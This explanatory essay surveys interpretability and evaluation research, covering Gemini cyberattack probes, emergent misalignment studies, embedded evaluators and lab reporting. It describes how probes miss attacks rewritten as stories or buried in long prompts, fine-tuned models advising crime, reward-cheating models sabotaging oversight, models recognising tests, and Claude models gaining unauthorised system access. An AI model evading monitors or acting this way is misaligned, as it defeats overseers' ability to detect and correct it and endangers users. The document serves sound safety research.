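The wording of a claim affects which tests can support it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates correlations, effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

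| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Refusal can be read from this layer | A probe that works on new prompts |
| Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | An intervention, averaged over many prompts |
| The model would have refused this particular prompt if its activation had been different | An intervention on that prompt, with a clear account of what stays fixed |
| This is *the* mechanism for refusal | Interventions that also rule out other routes |

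Joshi and colleagues consider claims of the third kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can, however, rerun a single prompt with one activation changed, an advantage over doctors, who cannot give the same patient a different treatment on the same day. The result applies only to that prompt.

A probe alone can support only the first claim, but that claim is often enough for a monitor. The people running the monitor need to know whether its alarms coincide with harmful requests, not whether the model uses the information the probe reads. A plan to steer the model or change its training through an internal direction relies on the second claim. Safety claims tend to rely on the fourth.

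Even a successful intervention can support less than it appears to. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers need interventions matched to a specific role before assigning that role to an attention head. It is not enough that a probe can read the relevant information from the head and that ablating the head has a reversible effect on behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) gives the example of a patch that changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. The measured effect is real, but the model doesn't ordinarily produce the behaviour that way.

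Published papers do not always make these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results. For example, a paper may say that a layer "encodes" a concept when the only experiment was fitting a probe. Someone who wants to act on a published finding should first work out which of the four claims the experiments support, because the probability of 0.95 in the example above applies only to the claim that was tested.

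### Can a proxy's record set the prior?

The example assumed a starting probability of 0.5, and the decision depends on that assumption. After two passes, the probability exceeds 0.9 only if it started above 0.3. A record of earlier predictions would be a better basis for the starting probability than a guess. If 14 of 20 similar predictions from small models had come true in large ones, the laboratory could reasonably start at about 0.7.

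Research on training data comes closest to having such a record. Developers often try a change of data on small models because retraining a large model for every change would cost too much. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well this works. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured each model's loss on six test sets. They then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also did so for the largest model.

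Losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the largest models on most of the test sets, although the small models had trained with 175 times less compute. The correlation could be high even when the small model's accuracy was no better than chance, as on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage. Loss can fall before the model improves enough to change which answer it ranks first.

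The exceptions were two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the correlation was weaker, especially for the smallest models. Predictions for individual questions were also less reliable on SQuAD than on HellaSwag.

How small a proxy can be depends on what it is for. In image classification, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate which training examples affect a large model's predictions. On ImageNet, a proxy 1,000 times smaller than the target lowered the score for these estimates only from 0.21 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect. When they used small language models to select training data for the largest one, the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the target's compute.

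Even for training data, these results are limited evidence. The largest language model had only 760 million parameters. The results also cover only ten datasets, and with ten points a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.98. A high correlation means that the small model ranks the datasets well, but the model may still mispredict how much better one is than another.

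More importantly, the record doesn't apply to mechanisms. Any language model's loss can be measured on any text, but a small model may lack the mechanism being studied. For example, the two smaller Chinchilla models had no working circuit for multiple-choice questions, though their loss on those questions might still have been informative about the effect of training data.

Interpretability has no comparable record, partly because researchers rarely write down a prediction about the large model before they test it. Most of the agreement between small and large models described in earlier sections comes from independent findings. Researchers also differ on what counts as success, for example when a circuit does the same job at a different depth. It is also unclear which predictions should be grouped together. A good record for induction heads would be a poor guide to factual recall, which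 changes location within the Qwen2.5 family. Billa's ranking of concepts, carried from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.1-8B, is the kind of result that belongs in such a record, but it covers only one pair of models.

A success rate calculated from published papers would probably be too high. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully selected examples and may leave out failures. Suppose researchers make 40 predictions and half come true, but they publish 18 of the 20 successes and only 5 of the 20 failures. The published success rate is then 18 out of 23, or 78 percent. A laboratory that started from this figure would reach a probability of 0.92 after one successful probe test, and would go ahead with the change to training. Starting from the true rate of 50 percent, it would reach only 0.75, and at that probability acting has an expected loss of 1.5B.

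Researchers could avoid this by registering their predictions before they examine the target model and then publishing all the results. Mahale's study shows that registration is practical for work on circuits, at least in a small model.

### The Gemini probes

A finding can hold in the target model and still fail in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how this nearly happened at Google DeepMind. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, not a smaller model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds very little cost because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas having a comparable language model read every request could double the cost.

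Security experts labelled short attack requests and similar-looking harmless ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes mainly on short prompts, with some conversations of several turns. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input that a deployed model receives. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Those in the attack set also included a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last repository.

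| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| New probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
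| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe looked respectable on short attacks and missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each of 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5, and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but the harmful tokens would need thousands of times the weight of the others to make up for their small number. (Kramár and colleagues write that this probe triggers too often on long prompts, but their own results show the opposite problem.)

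The obvious remedy of using the highest score of any token causes false alarms instead, especially on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million sets off the alarm, a prompt with 900,000 such tokens will set it off 59 percent of the time. One of the probes that used the highest score raised false alarms on 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

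The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The windows are short enough for a harmful passage to stand out but long enough to reduce the influence of a single odd token. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It independently found probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens, and the best of them did about as well as the selected one. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

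The researchers chose the score at which a probe raises the alarm by weighting different mistakes, much as in the rule with B and C. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. The first weight is so large because nearly all requests are ordinary. Suppose that 100 of every million short requests are attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 78 would be correct.

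It therefore makes sense to check the doubtful cases with a more accurate method. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was clearly high or low, and passed the rest to a language model. When about 8 percent of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe or the language model alone. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the combination clearly costs less than sending every case to the language model.

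Attackers who adapt to the defence remain an unsolved problem. For the last column of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and a second check confirmed that the resulting answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these rewritten attacks. It also missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

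Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. That seems reasonable for a monitor, which costs little, catches many unsophisticated attacks and works alongside other safeguards. The same evidence would be far too weak to support a claim that attackers cannot misuse Gemini.

The invented laboratory therefore needs to know more than the 0.95. It also needs the probability that a finding that holds in the large model will work on the inputs that matter in use. If that probability is 80 percent, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is again below the threshold. The laboratory can raise the second factor only by testing on data like the data the model will receive in use.

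### Is success on a task enough?

Kramár and colleagues judged their probes by the attacks the probes caught, and did not try to explain how Gemini represents a cyberattack. Neel Nanda, who advised the project and leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants more of the field to work this way. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how the team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how well they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the method was useful.

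It learned more when it began testing the autoencoders on concrete tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda now recommends a limited period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks, followed by a check on an objective task. This check protects researchers from fooling themselves. The task should also have a plausible connection to a long-term goal, because a true finding can still be useless. One of Nanda's main examples is the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

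Critics of this "pragmatic" approach answer that researchers can move a metric without understanding the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, steering with a feature for evaluation awareness improved the score, but steering with an unrelated feature improved it almost as much.

Joshi and colleagues make the objection more precise by arguing that success on a task is evidence about the wider goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail later. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which did well on their training distribution but failed when the data changed. They argue that the training data never determined which features should generalise, and that researchers who had asked about this beforehand could have expected the failure.

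In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of understanding networks completely. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. Barez and colleagues, also in this camp, argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden ways for future models to fail. Gao proposes measuring understanding itself, for instance by testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and making the criteria stricter as methods improve.

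The main difficulty is that complete explanations take a lot of work to produce and are hard to recognise. Barez and colleagues recount a dispute about small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes the clock arithmetic described earlier. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of what such networks learn. In 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. Since experts disagreed for two years about a toy network, a company should be slow to base a safety claim on a full explanation of a frontier model.

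*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps, argues that each gets something important right and misses something. The Gemini probes partly support that view. Tests on realistic tasks showed that the probes failed on long prompts, which an elegant explanation of the short-prompt results would not have revealed. But understanding why they failed helped the researchers design a better probe. It also suggests that the same problem is likely wherever a monitor averages over a long input with a small harmful part.

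The better approach depends partly on the action. Someone adding a monitor does not need to know the mechanism if the tests resemble real use closely enough. But measuring performance on more tasks cannot justify a claim that a model will behave well in untested situations. That claim needs some explanation of why the behaviour will persist.

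## Who does the work: labs, academics or outside evaluators?

Only people with access to a large model can test a finding in it. Research on *emergent misalignment* shows how much this matters, because academics and company staff have studied it with very different kinds of access. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated subjects.

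### Emergent misalignment at both ends

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several open models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They discovered that GPT-4o then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so they could read its answers but not its activations.

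Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that insecure code is only one of many triggers of emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

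Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments needed models that outsiders did not have. In one, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training made little difference. In the other, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. The misalignment still spread, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. They suggest that the training drew on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already had.

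They looked for this representation in GPT-4o as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using part of its pretraining data.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 percent of the answers incoherent.
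4. They steered the misaligned models away from these ten features to see whether the misalignment fell.

The most effective of the ten features was one for a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined. In some cases its activity rose before the model's answers showed any misalignment, so they propose using such features as an early warning during training. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

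The effect was weaker under more natural conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Also in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They even produced it with a rank-1 adapter, a small set of added weights that can push a layer's output along only one direction. Models this small take little compute to retrain, and retraining them many times with one setting changed is a good way to find out what the effect depends on.

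In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's feature analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that any training in that field would cause. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

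Vetter and colleagues then steered the ordinary version of each model with about 30 features. One feature in five produced misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 27B feature for requests to play a "harmful" or "uncensored" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. The highest rate from fine-tuning was 35 percent.

The 62 percent is close to a best case. It comes from 240 answers to eight questions, using the best of the features tested at the steering strength that gave the most misalignment without too much incoherence. The selected features in the other three models averaged only 2 to 5 percent, still far above the average of 0.2 percent or less for random features from the same list. Vetter and colleagues report that the steered Gemma model's answers sometimes included a note that the cruel suggestions were hypothetical. OpenAI used more questions and a different grader,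 so the rates in the two papers are not directly comparable.

Experiments on the open models confirmed the main claim about GPT-4o, that single features for misaligned characters can induce misaligned behaviour. All ten of OpenAI's features could also suppress misalignment, but the features that induced it most strongly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably remove it.

This reverses the usual order, since the researchers tested a claim about a large closed model in small open ones. Each group found the features from scratch in its own models, and neither transferred a vector between models.

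### What each group could not do

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the steering experiment in GPT-4o. The results in open models make OpenAI's account more believable, but they can't reveal an error in its analysis of GPT-4o. OpenAI was also able to use versions of its models without safety training, which outsiders would have had to approximate by undoing the training.

The academics could compare several model families and publish code that anyone can run. Vetter and colleagues also asked where the persona features come from. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched a million documents from an open web corpus for those that activated the features most. They found many stories about villains and domination.

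Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form or phrasing of the examples therefore matters as well as their subject. Someone with the real training data could check whether the open corpus was a fair substitute.

### Levels of access

The table shows what researchers can usually do at each level of access. Individual agreements vary, especially for fellowships and embedded evaluators.

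| Access | Probe | Patch | Steer | Retrain | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No | No | No | Sometimes, through a fine-tuning service | Freely |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Freely |
| Hosted open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the shared copy | Freely |
| Fellowship in a laboratory | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | With the laboratory's agreement |
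| Embedded evaluator | If the agreement covers activations | If the agreement covers activations | If the agreement covers activations | Rarely | After the developer's review |
| Staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After the company's review |

The National Deep Inference Fabric is the main example of a hosted service. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to the service, which runs it on a large open model and returns the results. Many people can share one copy of the model because each experiment changes the activations only for its own run. But retraining that copy would change it for everyone.

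Lab staff have the most technical freedom but often the least freedom to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the process affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but if it is right, some unwelcome results are missing from the literature because nobody ran the experiments.

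### Large open-weight models as targets

An academic who wants a large target can now download one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 2026, is among the strongest open-weight models. The first obstacle to studying such a model is memory:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with one trillion parameters, a size that open-weight models have already reached, would need the following amounts:

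| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | GPUs with 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 terabytes | 25 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1 terabyte | 13 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 7 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need memory for the computation. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't lower them, because all the experts still have to be in memory.

Recorded activations take up far less space. Suppose the model has 60 layers and its activations have 7,000 numbers each. Recording every layer for 10,000 tokens at 16-bit precision takes

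10,000 × 60 × 7,000 × 2 bytes = 8.4 gigabytes,

which fits on a laptop. So once somebody else hosts the model, an academic can analyze the results with ordinary equipment.

Retraining is much harder because standard fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including several extra numbers that the optimizer keeps for each one. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 GPUs. Vetter and colleagues used less memory by loading their models at 4-bit precision and training only small adapters. At that precision, the weights of Gemma 3 27B take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a single GPU. A trillion-parameter model would still require at least seven GPUs. Rounding weights to 4 bits also changes the activations slightly, so it would be sensible to confirm important results at higher precision.

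Researchers also need tools that fit the model. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that others had trained and released for their four models, but training one for a trillion-parameter model would be a large project. Researchers might not need one, though. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and so can study the network directly.

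Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a working hypothesis that contradicts the common view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. In one of the main results, 99 to 100 percent of an image model's last-layer neurons became easy to interpret after improvements to the architecture. If language models turn out to be similar, academics will need much less computation to study large ones.

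A large open-weight model is closer to a closed model in size and ability than a small one is, but a finding in Kimi K3.1 Pro is still only a prediction about Claude or GPT. Downloaded weights also don't usually come with the training data or intermediate checkpoints, which limits their use for studying how a mechanism developed.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model.

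Its other reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which an evaluator who sees only the outputs cannot do.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The same month, OpenAI set out its expectations of outside assessors, including that they give the company time to fix problems before publishing (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

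On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit evaluator METR. The fourth, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

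| Organisation | What it will assess | Access named in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to monitor and debug them | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
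| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents |

Only Goodfire's terms mention model internals. The others do not clearly rule out work on activations, but they do not state a right to probe, patch or steer. A checkpoint contains all of a model's weights, so anyone who can load one and run their own code can also record its activations. But METR's terms refer to "sampling" checkpoints, which normally means having them generate text. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models, though its terms emphasise chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

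Goodfire has the clearest access to internals of the four but may be the least independent. It reports mainly to researchers at OpenAI, the company it is examining, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition.

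Transluce describes the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report. It can also publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

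Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research has more time, with a team of six for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

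Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article also reports a warning from Nightingale researchers that these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the four organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

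### Access and evidence

Even full access does not by itself produce evidence, because the evaluator also needs tests that can detect the problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, tests for it, and finds nothing. If the tests would catch a real tendency 30 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, the probability falls only to 41 percent. If they would catch it 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 9 percent.

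Both evaluators could truthfully write that they had access to the model and found no problem. Readers also need to know how likely the tests were to find a problem if there was one. The evaluator could estimate this with positive controls, for instance by asking the developer to include a few models deliberately trained to behave badly among those under test, without saying which they are. If the evaluator caught nine out of ten, a clean result on the real model would be fairly strong evidence that it doesn't have that kind of problem, though the earlier caveat about planted behaviour still applies.

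Access to activations would mainly help evaluators detect more of the behaviour that leaves no trace in a model's output. It would be less useful for checking whether a company's monitors cover all its internal systems, which requires documents and conversations with staff. Apollo Research therefore proposes that evaluators start from the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one. The claim then determines what kind of access the evaluator needs.

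Evaluators also need enough resources and somebody to act on what they find. Apollo warns that without both, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team is also moving toward evaluation and monitoring. For years it mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses more on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

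One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar change, with GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, access to raw chains of thought, a central part of Transluce's agreement, will become less useful. Evaluators without access to activations would then fall further behind company staff.

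Real incidents are another reason. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during security testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR.

A review of incidents is narrower than a permanent role inside the company, but it raises the same question about access. METR could use transcripts to establish what the models did, but Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. To check Anthropic's account of that thinking, METR would need the model's activations, or at least a way to repeat the analysis.

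If teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind shift their focus to near-term problems in their newest models, academics will do more of the slow work of tracing complete mechanisms, mostly in open models.

Anthropic has released some tools that could help them. One came from its fellowship programme, where Kola Ayonrinde led an improvement to the *Jacobian lens*, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The lens estimates how small changes in an activation would affect later computation, and averages these estimates over many positions in a text, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate estimate to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings.

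The result is still one linear map per layer, which takes little compute to apply. In the team's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic released the code and the fitted lenses, with an online demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. These releases help outsiders study open models, but outsiders can't determine from them alone whether a finding also holds in Claude.

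### Should laboratories report back?

Necula (2026), in *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, proposes that laboratories close this gap by routinely reporting what they find when they apply methods from independent safety research to their own models, or look in those models for the phenomena that outsiders study. Necula, who is fairly new to the field, argues that this would take the laboratories little effort and help outsiders choose better research directions.

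Research on emergent misalignment shows that outside researchers and labs can share this work. Betley and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, found the effect. OpenAI then looked for its cause in GPT-4o and published a method, which academics applied to open models. But OpenAI chose to do this, and outsiders had no way to request it. Under Necula's proposal, a researcher who found that a probe worked in three sizes of an open model might be able to learn whether it also works in a closed one.

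Staff time is likely to cost more than computation. By the earlier estimate, a fixed test in a model with 400 billion parameters takes about eight minutes on one GPU, but somebody also has to adapt the code to the company's systems and check the result. If this takes three working days per method, testing 20 methods a year would take 60 days, or about a quarter of one person's time. That seems affordable for a large company, but much less so if every academic group can submit whatever it likes, so an outside body would probably have to choose the 20.

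In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says that it chooses problems according to its comparative advantage. That principle gives laboratories a reason to accept this work, because only a company's staff, or evaluators it admits, can test a method on its closed models.

Security is a stronger objection to publishing some results than others. A report that a steering vector disables refusals in a closed model is of little help to attackers, because they can't add vectors to the model without stealing its weights. But attackers could immediately use a report that a monitor misses certain attacks, because anyone can write a prompt. Google DeepMind nevertheless published the weaknesses of its Gemini probes, including their failures on long prompts. A lab could also delay such a report until it had fixed the problem, as software companies often do with security flaws.

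Commercial secrecy is easier to accommodate. Companies often keep a model's size and architecture confidential, and a full description of an experiment could reveal both. But most predictions from proxy models can be tested without disclosing these details. The laboratory could report that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 about 60 percent of the way through the model, and that a random direction reached 0.52, without giving the number of layers or parameters. Outsiders could not use such results to work out precisely how they change with model size, but they could count how many predictions came true.

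Selective publication is the hardest problem. A company has little reason to announce that a promising safety method fails on its own model, and the review process that the former OpenAI employee described would make such an announcement less likely. Suppose outsiders submit 20 methods and the lab reports eight successes and nothing else. The true success rate could be from 40 to 100 percent, depending on what happened to the other 12.

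As with registered predictions, the remedy is to set the list of methods in advance and publish an entry for each one, even if it says only that the company withheld the result or never ran the test. If the company reported eight successes, six failures and six withheld results, readers would know that the success rate among all 20 methods was between 40 and 70 percent. They could also see whether the company withheld more results in some years than in others.

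Embedded evaluators could run these tests instead of the company's staff, which would make it harder to leave out failures. They would need access to activations and the right to publish every result, including those from internal models. The current agreement between OpenAI and Transluce does not grant that right to publish, and access to activations does not appear in its terms.
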